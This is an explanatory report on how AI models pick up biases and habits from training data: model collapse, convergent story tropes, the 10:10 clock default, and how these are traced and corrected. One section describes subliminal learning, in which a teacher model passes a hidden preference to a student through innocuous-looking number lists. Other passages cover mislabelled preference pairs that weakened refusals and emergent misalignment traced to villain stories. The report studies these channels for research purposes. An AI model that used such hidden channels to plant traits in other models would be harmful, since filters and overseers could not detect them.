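Model-written text can also return to training through the web. People publish what a model writes, a crawler collects it along with human writing, and a developer trains the next model on the mixture. That model's output then goes through the same process. Some developers also add synthetic data deliberately, as K2-Horizon's makers did on a large scale.

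*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gathers estimates of how much text this affects. One analysis of unusual vocabulary estimated that people had used a language model on at least 13.5% of PubMed abstracts from 2024. Another estimated that models had modified 22% of the content of computer science papers by September 2024. "Delve" and "meticulous" also became abruptly more common in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. A developer who filtered out all machine-written text would therefore still collect some of the habit in people's own words.

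Rare cases are the most vulnerable when a model learns from another model's output. Suppose a type of answer has a probability $p$, and the next model learns only from $n$ samples. The chance that none of the samples contains it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If an answer has a one in a thousand chance of appearing in each independent sample, there is about a 37% chance that a thousand samples will all miss it. A model that only copied the frequencies in those samples would then give the missing answer a probability of zero, and no later model could learn it from that model's output. Real models don't usually assign exactly zero, but they have the same difficulty learning something that their examples leave out.

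Preference tuning can speed up the loss. If each model learns only from the previous model's output, and tuning then squares the probabilities, the share of the more common answer in the earlier 60/40 split rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

Shumailov and colleagues made this danger widely known in a 2024 *Nature* article. They reported that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output first lost rare cases and eventually got worse overall, a decline they called model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

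The worst results came from replacing the original data with each new generation's output, which developers have little reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models did not collapse when researchers added the synthetic data to the original data instead.

A model that estimates a single average shows why this helps. Let $v$ be the variance of its estimate (the average squared error) after training on one batch of real data. If each new generation trains only on a batch produced by the last, each one adds another $v$, and after $G$ generations the variance is $Gv$. If all earlier batches stay in the collection, the newest is only one part in $g$ at generation $g$. Its random error moves the estimate by $1/g$ as much, which adds only $v/g^2$. The total is

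$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{G^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v$$

After ten generations, the variance is 10 times the original if each batch of data replaces the last, and 1.55 times if the data accumulate. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from the limit that the second figure approaches over further generations, which is π²/6, or about 1.64.

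Synthetic data can do harm even when the error has a limit. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that some damage generally remains unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero. That study kept the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaced a real one. *Position* (2025), which reviews the dispute, argues that keeping a constant share of real data is enough to avoid collapse but not always necessary. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the real share approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases in which collapse still happens quickly.

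Keeping the original data gives less protection against a habit that tuning adds each time. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* used ordinary random samples from each model in its experiments, and left the study of output that people had filtered or rated to later work. In the 60/40 example, suppose that each generation keeps the original data and adds a batch of output of the same size. The more common answer then rises to 69%, 77% and 83% over three generations. That is slower than the rise to 96%, but the share still grows because every new batch favours the same answer. The goblins are a practical example of how such a bias can build up.

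### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Filtering out suspicious words may not stop a model from inheriting a bias. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that one model could pass a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with, for instance, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

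The effect depended on the teacher and the student coming from the same model or from closely matched ones, and it generally failed when they came from different model families. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message about cats that any model could read, since such a message should have worked regardless of the student's origin.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. It is simplest if training, rather than a prompt, gives the teacher its trait. Let $\Delta$ be the small change that this training makes to the parameters, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on number sequences respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student learns to reduce the squared difference, its first step is in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. The extent to which this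 step follows the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta^{\top} J^{\top} J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Copying the numbers therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it partly in the same direction. That change also produced the teacher's liking for cats, so the student can pick up some of it. The argument doesn't apply to a student with a different starting point, because its $J$ is different.

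Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a version of Qwen2.5. Others have since reported it in Gemma 3. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect results from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether this explains the results in its models. If the argument is right, the risk may be smaller when developers train all of a model's parameters. The condition about starting points still matters in practice, because developers may well meet it when they train a new version of a model on an older version's answers.

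### Similar answers from different developers

Models from different developers also share habits. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used prompts such as "Write a story" to collect 20,000 stories from four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, which included "Elias", "Elara" and "clockmaker".

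The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its model OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source there. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Stories by the four models | Novels, 2007–2021 | Fiction in OLMo 3's pre-training data | Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
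| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

All three words were more common in the post-training stories than in the pre-training fiction, but far less common than in the models' own stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, about 4%, contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% among stories used for fine-tuning, 8.0% for preference tuning and 10.9% for reinforcement learning.

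A model that matched its training frequencies would not write lighthouse stories most of the time. Raising probabilities to a power could make them that common if the other stories were varied enough. For example, if lighthouse stories made up 4% of the total and 96 other kinds made up 1% each, a power of 4 would raise the lighthouse share to about 73%. However, Hamilton and Mimno found the lighthouse stories scattered across many topics, so they may not act as a single kind. The researchers speculate that tuning steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, which leaves lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

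*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) argues more broadly that language models are converging on the same answers to open-ended questions. In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant answer, a river, and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and in 90.2% of a set that Jiang and colleagues had shared, where weaving appeared in only 3.3%. The answers were highly concentrated, though not in the way that Jiang and colleagues described. "Time" also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues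 tried.

Their larger objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same prompt with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will naturally be more alike than a metaphor and a recipe. Jiang and colleagues counted two answers as converging if their similarity score was above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas still passed this threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But Jiang and colleagues did not collect answers from people, who might also compare time to a river.

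*Antislop* (2025) compared model output with human writing and found that many models overuse the same words and phrases. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words in 66 of 67 models, and variants of "voice barely a whisper" were among the 40 most overused phrases in 46 of them. Models also have individual favourites. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* gives the name "Elara" as typical of Google's Gemma.

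Models from different developers could pick up the same habits if the developers use the same preference data, hire raters with similar tastes or train on one another's output. Hamilton and Mimno suspect shared preference data, but the other companies don't publish theirs. Researchers could test part of this explanation by repeating OLMo 3's post-training without the 3,053 stories and checking whether lighthouses still appear in the model's writing.

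## How developers detect a bias and trace its source

A developer can often detect an inherited bias from a model's outputs alone. Tracing it to its source is harder because it requires the training data and sometimes a second training run.

### Comparing the answers with the truth

The simplest test compares how often a model gives an answer with how often that answer is right. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "10:10" for 28 of the 118 photographed clocks.

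If the model chose at random from the 720 times on the dial, it would say "10:10" an average of about 0.16 times in 118 answers. It would say it three or more times in only about one in 1,500 such tests. The correct number of "10:10" answers was also close to zero.

An even spread over 720 times isn't always a fair comparison, since a model may round to the nearest five minutes. Rounding leaves 144 possible answers and raises the expected number of "10:10" answers to 0.8, still far below the observed 28. But rounding can change the conclusion when a bias is weaker. Llama 4 Scout answered "10:10" for 5 of the 270 computer-made clocks. The chance of five or more is about 1 in 20,000 if all 720 times are equally likely, but about 1 in 25 if the model rounds to five minutes.

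Someone has to read an image generator's pictures before counting anything. Cazzaniga put each drawn dial into one class by going down a fixed list: correct, 10:10, the time requested for another clock in the picture, hands swapped, hands overlapping, other error, and unreadable. A dial was correct if the minute hand was within 5 minutes of its target and the hour hand within 0.6 hours. These classes separate the 10:10 default from other kinds of error.

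### Changing one detail

Vo and colleagues made a counterfactual test by adding legs to animals. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) made one by recolouring objects with a well-known colour, such as strawberries. They found a picture of each object on a white background, to keep out other clues, and had a vision-language model suggest likely colours for it. They then chose one of the five least likely common colours and changed only the object's hue, which preserved its texture and shading. This produced 575 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures.

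The researchers asked three models two questions about the pictures. Asked "What color is this strawberry?", the models got 82% to 84% of the altered colours right. Asked "What color are most strawberries?", they got 84% to 87% right with an ordinary picture but only 38% to 47% with an altered one, because they relied too much on the picture and too little on what they had learned. A model that misses an extra leg therefore doesn't necessarily favour its prior in every task, perhaps because colour is easier to see than a leg.

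Because models choose their answers partly at random, a tester should repeat each question. *BaseRSI* (2026) describes ten runs on a picture of a rhea, a large flightless bird, with three legs. The model answered "two" in nine of them, so a single run would have had a one in ten chance of missing the error. For a wolf with five legs, it answered "four" all ten times.

Testers can also remove detail from a picture instead of changing it. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred the pictures in 12 benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were indistinguishable. On average, the three models gave the same answer at every step for between 29% and 48% of the questions. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but many must have come from the question or from general knowledge.

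Zhou and colleagues also stress that the unchanged answers stayed accurate. On RePOPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture, 93.3% of them were right, compared with 92.7% of all answers to the sharp pictures. An answer's accuracy can't change if the answer doesn't, so the share of answers that stay the same is the more useful result.

### Asking an open question many times

To detect a bias in how a model answers questions with no right answer, such as its favourite animal, developers need many samples. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, a language model from Alibaba, several versions of such questions and sampled each one ten times at temperature 1. The model named the panda in 13.4% of its answers about animals and New York City in 75.8% of its answers about places.

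The number of answers determines how small a habit the test can detect. If a model gives an answer in a share $p$ of $n$ independent samples, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The percentages for Qwen3-14B are consistent with 500 answers per topic, which would give the panda's share a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. With ten answers, the standard error would be 11 points. A tester also needs a baseline, such as people's answers or the same model's answers before a stage of training.

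### Finding habits nobody thought to test

All of these tests require someone to suspect a habit first. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) developed a way to search for unexpected habits by comparing two versions of a model. They compared OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the same family as OLMo 3, just before and just after preference tuning.

The method uses activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. For each prompt, the researchers collected an answer from both versions. They fed both answers through the earlier version, averaged the activations over each answer and subtracted one average from the other. The result, $v_b$, represents how the model's behaviour changed. They did the same for each pair of preferred and rejected answers in the tuning data, which gave a vector $v_d$ for what that pair teaches. They then scored how closely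 the two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\text{score} = \frac{v_b \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_b \rVert\,\lVert v_d \rVert}$$

A computer program then grouped prompts and training pairs with similar scores, and the researchers read the groups. They found that the tuned model had started to bold section titles and to give longer replies to short greetings such as "Hi". It had also become worse at refusing some harmful requests. Many of the training pairs linked to this last change were mislabelled, with the harmful answer marked as better.

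Xiao and Aranguri tested that link by retraining. They ranked all 378,341 pairs, removed the top 30,000 and repeated the preference tuning, which reduced the rate of harmful answers by about 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model judge every pair. They did not retrain to check the causes of the bold titles or the longer greetings, because each check requires a full tuning run.

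### Searching the training text

If developers suspect that a phrase came from the training data, they can search for it there. Reading trillions of tokens for each search would take too long, so they build an index called a suffix array. A program lists every position in the text and sorts the positions alphabetically by the words that follow. This puts all occurrences of "ten past ten" together in the list. To find them, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats with the other half. For 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 steps. The number of matching entries is the number of times the phrase occurs.

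*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses such an index to link a model's answers to its training text. It covers the full training data of the OLMo models, which is 3.2 billion documents for the largest one. Starting from each position in an answer, the tool finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the data, and drops any run that is part of a longer one. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each remaining run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long or to contain unusual words. The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how well their words match the whole conversation. Finding the runs and documents takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

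In one example, an OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in a piece of hobbit fan fiction. The model may have learned the phrase there, or it may have written the same words without that document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes.

Exact matching also misses text that has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on program code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method at ranking the true source first. The new names broke long matches into short pieces that occur in many documents.

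Developers usually learn more about an inherited bias by counting how often a pattern appears in the training data than by finding a single match. Hamilton and Mimno, for example, learned far more from their word counts than they would have from finding one story about an Elias. A text index can't count clocks showing 10:10, so developers would have to run a clock-reading program on the pictures.

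### Estimating the influence of each example

Influence functions estimate how an output would change if developers removed one training example and trained the model again. Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on training example $z$, which is the direction in parameter space that increases this loss fastest. Let $g_q$ be the same for the output in question, and let $H$, called the Hessian, describe how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. The influence of $z$ on the output is

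$$I(z, q) = g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

Without $z$, training would no longer push the parameters against $g_z$, so they would shift. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts the missing push into that shift, which is small in directions where the other examples hold the parameters in place. Multiplying by $g_q$ then gives the shift's effect on the output. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on the output would rise without $z$. A positive value means that $z$ made the output more likely.

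In a simple example, a model has only one parameter, the share of clocks that show 10:10. The developer fits it by least squares to 100 pictures, 60 of which show that time, so the parameter is 60%. The formula predicts that removing one of the 60 would reduce it to 59.6%. The exact answer is 59/99, or about 59.596%. The estimate is very accurate, but this kind of bias is still difficult to trace because each picture has only a tiny influence and the default comes from all 60 together.

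The calculation is much harder for a large model because $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter. With 7 billion parameters, $H$ would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead retrieves training passages similar to the output, and describes this as a proxy rather than a causal account.

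Even with an approximation, the computer has to calculate a gradient for every training example. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that influence functions took 1,161 seconds for 1,000 examples. At that rate, a billion examples would take about 37 years on the same hardware.

### Do influence functions find the right examples?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on small language models they had trained themselves. They chose four patterns of English grammar. One involved words such as "anymore", which usually need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". For each pattern, they trained one model on all the text, up to 5.6 billion tokens, and another on the same text without the sentences containing the pattern.

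The largest model trained on all the text preferred the correct sentence in 86% of pairs that tested words like "anymore". This fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the sentences that contained the pattern were left out of training. The researchers therefore knew which sentences had taught the model the pattern, and could check whether influence functions ranked them highly.

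The results varied with the pattern. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. The figure was at most 51% for words like "anymore" and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself". A simple keyword search scored 100% on reflexives. Many of the high-ranked sentences that lacked the pattern were related to it, so they may have helped the model learn it.

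Facts were harder to trace. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the most influential sentences for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France mentioned only one of the two places. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites similar findings and notes that no attribution method has been best at every task. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model in their study only once, and the models were small, so larger ones may give different results.

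Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues traced generated pictures back to the training pictures that influenced them in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024). They made an image generator unlearn one of its own pictures, then looked for the training pictures on which its loss had changed most. When they retrained generators from scratch without those pictures, they found that their method identified influential pictures better than earlier methods did. Nobody appears to have tried this on clocks. It might not work well, because if thousands of adverts show clocks at ten past ten, removing the few hundred most influential would leave plenty of others.

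### Tracing a habit instead of one output

Developers usually want to explain a habit that appears in many outputs. Kowal and colleagues adapted influence functions to do this. They represent a trait, such as flattery, by a direction $v$ in the model's activations. They measure the trait's strength in a text $x$ as $v \cdot a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the model's activations for that text. They then replace $g_q$ in the formula with the gradient of that strength to find which training examples strengthen the trait.

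To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples were flawed, such as by giving bad medical advice. Such data can make a model behave badly even on unrelated topics. They then removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the models and measured the bad behaviour again. For the main model and trait they report, the new method worked best on all four datasets. It took as long as ordinary influence functions, but a shortcut that only multiplies each example's activations by $v$ was about 20 times faster and often did as well as influence functions.

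### Predicting a quirk before training

Finding a problem in a dataset would be cheaper before training than after. If the skew is visible, counting may be enough to find it. A developer who finds that half the clocks in a dataset show 10:10 can expect a model trained on it to favour that time. Some datasets pass on a preference that isn't stated anywhere in them, as in the experiments where a model acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

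Wang and colleagues tried to predict such hidden effects. Before fine-tuning a model on a dataset, they ran every example through the model and averaged its activations at the last token. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered questions about its favourite animal, leader or place. If the answers shifted towards pandas, for example, they predicted that fine-tuning on the dataset would have the same effect. The table compares their predictions for Qwen3-14B with what happened after fine-tuning.

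| Preference hidden in the data | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for the panda and the UK were close. For Reagan, the method predicted the right direction but greatly underestimated the change. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the share fell to 3.4%. Training on ordinary data reduced it further, to 0.8%, so the biased data may have pushed the model slightly towards New York while fine-tuning in general pushed it away.

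A keyword filter and a language model judge found nothing suspicious in these datasets, so even a rough warning would be useful. The prediction took about 450 seconds of GPU time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for training. But the researchers tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result, which may make the method look more accurate than it would be in practice. Their datasets also contained only biased examples, and a small biased part of a large dataset would be harder to detect.

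### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine how a model comes to favour a default answer over others. A language model passes its input through dozens of layers, each of which updates the activations for every token. A method called the logit lens reads a provisional answer from a middle layer by converting its activations into word probabilities, which the model normally does only after the last layer. Alternatively, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from the middle layer's activations.

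Zhou and colleagues used probes to study Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model with 36 layers. They took 197 pairs of pictures from Vo and colleagues' test, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. The model counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the altered ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer to both pictures.

The probes read the activations at the last token of the question, from which the model produces its answer. In about half the cases where the model gave the familiar count, a reliable probe at some earlier layer had given the correct count a probability above 50%, before later layers shifted to the familiar one. In the 7B version, the share was 62.5%.

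A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore compared how far the altered picture moved the activations towards the new count with how much it changed the model's final preference between the two counts. The relationship was weak in layers 12 to 23 and about seven times as strong in layers 24 to 35.

Next, while the model processed an ordinary picture, they replaced the last token's activations at one layer with those from the altered picture and let the model continue. Replacements in the early and middle layers had little effect. The effect on the log-odds of the new count over the familiar one jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27 and reached 0.301 at the last layer. Almost all of the jump came from the attention step, in which a token takes in information from other tokens.

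A replacement at the very end gives the model's output for the altered picture, so 0.301 is the full effect of the extra leg. The leg raises the odds of the correct count over the familiar one by a factor of only $e^{0.301}$, or about 1.35, which is far too little to overcome a strong prior. The weak effect of early replacements is harder to interpret, because later layers can still draw information from the ordinary picture and undo the change.

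*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) reports a similar sequence in a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The model had to say which numbered dot a line would hit if extended. In logit lens readings, the correct answer, 1, reached a probability of 40% to 50% in the middle layers, but the last layers replaced it with answers around 5. People make a similar error with this illusion.

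The picture can also override the prior in the late layers. When Golovanevsky and colleagues showed a model a blue strawberry and asked what colour most strawberries are, the learned answer, red, was often ahead in the later layers until blue overtook it near the end. This late switch to the pictured colour made the answer wrong.

Probes can also mislead. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that the correct count was often readable early in models that went on to answer wrongly. But the researchers suspect that some probes trained to predict errors had only learned to recognise cluttered pictures, on which models make more mistakes. In *From Perception to Integration* (2026), the correct answer stayed readable in some late layers even though replacing the activations there no longer reliably changed the output.

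These experiments can show where in a model the default overtakes the right answer, but not which training examples caused it.

### From a possible source to a cause

A matching passage in the training data shows only that the model could have learned the bias from it. An attribution score is stronger evidence because it estimates how much an example contributed, but Sindlinger and colleagues' results show that the estimate can point to the wrong sentences. The best evidence comes from removing or changing the suspected data, retraining the model and finding that the bias weakens. Ideally, researchers also train a comparison model with the same amount of randomly chosen data removed, and repeat each run because two training runs can differ by chance.

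Retraining takes a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of how language models learn grammar, reports that checking its attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Researchers can use a quick search to find candidates, rank them by attribution, and retrain to test only the most likely ones.

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on computer-generated pictures of instruments, including clocks set to evenly spread times. The number of "10:10" answers on the 118 photographs then fell from 28 to 4. They present this as evidence that the default came from skewed training data. The result shows that new data can weaken the default, but the same training might also have weakened a default that came from something else.

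### When the training data are secret

Outsiders can run any test that needs only a model's answers, so they can establish whether a bias exists, how strong it is and whether it changes between versions. If the developer has released the model's parameters, outsiders can also study its activations and fine-tune it on their own data.

Developers can look for a bias's source by searching an open collection of text similar to what the model probably learned from. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) did this for models that behaved badly after fine-tuning on narrow data. It linked the behaviour to features inside the models, and those features to stories about villains and domination in such a collection. This shows what kind of text could produce the features, but not that the models had learned from those particular stories.

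A distinctive error, such as Whisper's subtitle credits, can be stronger evidence of a bias's source than a clock at ten past ten. Adverts, stock photographs and other models' pictures could all have contributed to the clock.

Outsiders can also reproduce a bias in an open model and test its cause there, although a closed model may have acquired the same bias in another way.

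## How developers correct a bias, and what the corrections cost

Developers can weaken a bias without knowing where it came from. They can change the training data, how the model learns from it, the model's design or how people use the finished model. All four have reduced errors on clocks, but the gains often shrink on clocks that look different from those in training.

### Clocks drawn by a program

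Few photographs of clocks give the time in the caption, but a program can draw a clock showing any time and label it correctly. In 2021, Yang and colleagues used a program like this, which varied the colours, numerals, tick marks and hands. It could also add blur, shadows and stray lines, or tilt the dial as if it had been photographed from the side.

The clock-reading system trained on these drawings worked in three steps. An existing object detector found the clock and cropped the picture around it. One network estimated the viewing angle and straightened the dial, and another chose one of the 720 times.

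Making the drawings less perfect helped much more than the straightening step. On COCO photographs where the detector had found the clock, a system trained on clean, front-facing drawings read 12.2% correctly. Blur and colour changes raised this to 16.3%, tilted dials to 47.8%, and shadows and stray lines to 57.9%. The straightening network then raised it only to 59.6%.

The researchers next added 3,443 time-lapse videos of clocks, without labelling any by hand. Because time passes at a steady rate, a program could correct the system's misreadings. If the system read four evenly spaced frames as 3:00, 3:10, 4:17 and 3:30, the program would change the third label to 3:20. (4:17 is how 3:20 reads with the hands swapped.) The program kept a video if more than 70% of the readings fell within three minutes of a steady line, and the researchers retrained the system on the corrected frames. After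 five rounds they had about 1.5 million labelled frames, and accuracy had reached 82.9%, or 80.4% including pictures in which the detector missed the clock.

### Synthetic clocks and real photographs

General vision-language models have gained less from synthetic clocks. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned such models on three kinds of picture: plain drawings from a version of Yang's program, photorealistic clocks that an image generator made from similar drawings, and the 7,236 real pictures in TickTockVQA's training set. They tested the models on TickTockVQA's other 5,247 pictures, which came from different collections. The table gives the share of clocks read correctly. The last row includes a second stage of training, called Swap-DPO.

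| Training | Llama 3.2 11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41% | 6.04% | 2.12% |
| Plain synthetic clocks | 22.09% | 16.12% | not tested |
| Photorealistic synthetic clocks | 23.04% | 14.75% | not tested |
| Real photographs | 45.78% | 20.34% | 34.21% |
| Real photographs, then Swap-DPO | 46.22% | 23.06% | 35.32% |

Training on real photographs made Llama about twice as accurate as training on synthetic clocks, apparently with far fewer pictures. In a separate test of dataset size, Qwen scored 18.3% after training on a million plain synthetic clocks. It got the same score in the main experiment when answers that swapped the hands counted as correct, so the synthetic set in the table probably also contained a million pictures. With only 12,000 synthetic clocks, Qwen scored 7.1%, which is no better than its 7.3% without training if the whole dataset-size test used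 this lenient scoring. Training on the 7,236 photographs raised its score to 22.8%.

Photorealism alone made little difference. Photorealistic clocks helped Qwen less than plain ones did, but helped Llama slightly more. Choi and colleagues suspect that the image generator shifted the hands slightly, making some labels wrong, which could explain Qwen's result.

The photographs also resemble the test pictures in their settings, since both show clocks in rooms and streets. Some of the photographs' advantage may therefore come from teaching the model to find the clock rather than read its hands. Cropping every picture to the dial before training and testing would show how much of the advantage comes from this.

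It is unclear whether the fine-tuned models are better than Yang's older system. Choi and colleagues report that the older system read 18.5% of their test pictures correctly, but Yang and colleagues had reported 77% to 80% on pictures from the same three sources, with a stricter rule for the minutes. The new test has more pictures, but if it includes all the old ones, the earlier results imply a score of at least 67%, even if the system misread every added picture. Choi and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may come from a mistake in the set-up, such as leaving out the cropping step.

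Labelling the pictures probably takes the most work in this correction. A training run took about eight hours on eight graphics processors, but at least two of the researchers had to read each of the 12,483 clocks. Even after both stages of training, Llama misread more than half the test pictures. It did worst on wristwatches, with 28% correct, and best on clocks in drawings and graphics, with 63%.

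### Teaching a model which hand is which

Swap-DPO tries to correct one error, confusing the hour and minute hands. It is a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the form of preference tuning that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each training picture, the preferred answer is the true time. The rejected answer is the fine-tuned model's own answer if it misread the picture, or the time with the hands swapped if it read the picture correctly. For example, if the model correctly read a clock at 2:35, the preferred answer is 2:35 and the rejected answer is 7:13.

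Training then reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{q(y^+ \mid x)}{q_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{q(y^- \mid x)}{q_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $x$ is the picture with its question, $y^+$ the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, $q$ the model in training and $q_0$ a frozen copy from before this stage. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Choi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of 2:35 and halves that of 7:13, the bracket becomes $\log 4$ and the loss falls to 0.507.

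Swap-DPO added only 0.44 percentage points to Llama's accuracy, or 23 more clocks read correctly out of 5,247. Gemma gained 1.1 points and Qwen 2.7. Llama had little to gain, because counting swapped answers as correct would have raised its score before this stage by only 2.3 points. Most of its remaining errors were of other kinds.

Swap-DPO also hardly reduced the swaps in Llama. Counting swapped answers as correct raised Llama's accuracy by 2.32 points before Swap-DPO and 2.26 points after. The gain was 2.06 points for a comparison model trained with random wrong times as the rejected answers. Across the three models, Swap-DPO reduced the average gain from 2.55 points to 2.28. Differences this small could change if the researchers repeated the training.

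### Rewarding correct readings

In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, Lin and colleagues compared fine-tuning on labelled examples with reinforcement learning, in which a program scored the model's own answers. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B each way on the same 3,900 computer-generated pictures, 100 for each of 39 instrument designs, with readings chosen at random.

For reinforcement learning, the reward for each answer was

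$$R = 0.9\,c_{\text{all}} + 0.1\,c_{\text{fmt}}$$

where $c_{\text{all}}$ is 1 if the value lies in the accepted range and the unit is right, and $c_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the answer follows the required layout. Otherwise each is 0. The model answered every question eight times, and training made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose all eight have the right layout but only two give the right reading. The two earn 1.0 each, the other six earn 0.1, and the average is 0.325, so training favours the two correct answers. If all eight readings are wrong, every answer earns 0.1 and the picture teaches the model nothing about reading the dial. Lin and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for near misses, but the results were almost the same.

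| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Real instruments read correctly | Computer-made instruments read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 10.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.7% | 35.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 12.5% | 29.7% |
| Fine-tuning on written reasoning and the answers | 8.8% | 21.7% |

All three methods improved the model on new computer-made pictures. On photographs, reinforcement learning helped, but both kinds of fine-tuning made the model worse than it had been before any training. The fine-tuned models had overfitted, meaning they had learned features of their training examples that don't carry over to other cases.

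Fine-tuning on written reasoning did the most harm. GPT-5.2 wrote the reasoning after seeing both the picture and the correct reading, so it could have given plausible steps to an answer it could not have read from the dial itself. A model trained on such explanations might learn to write convincing steps without looking more closely at the pointer, though the researchers did not test this.

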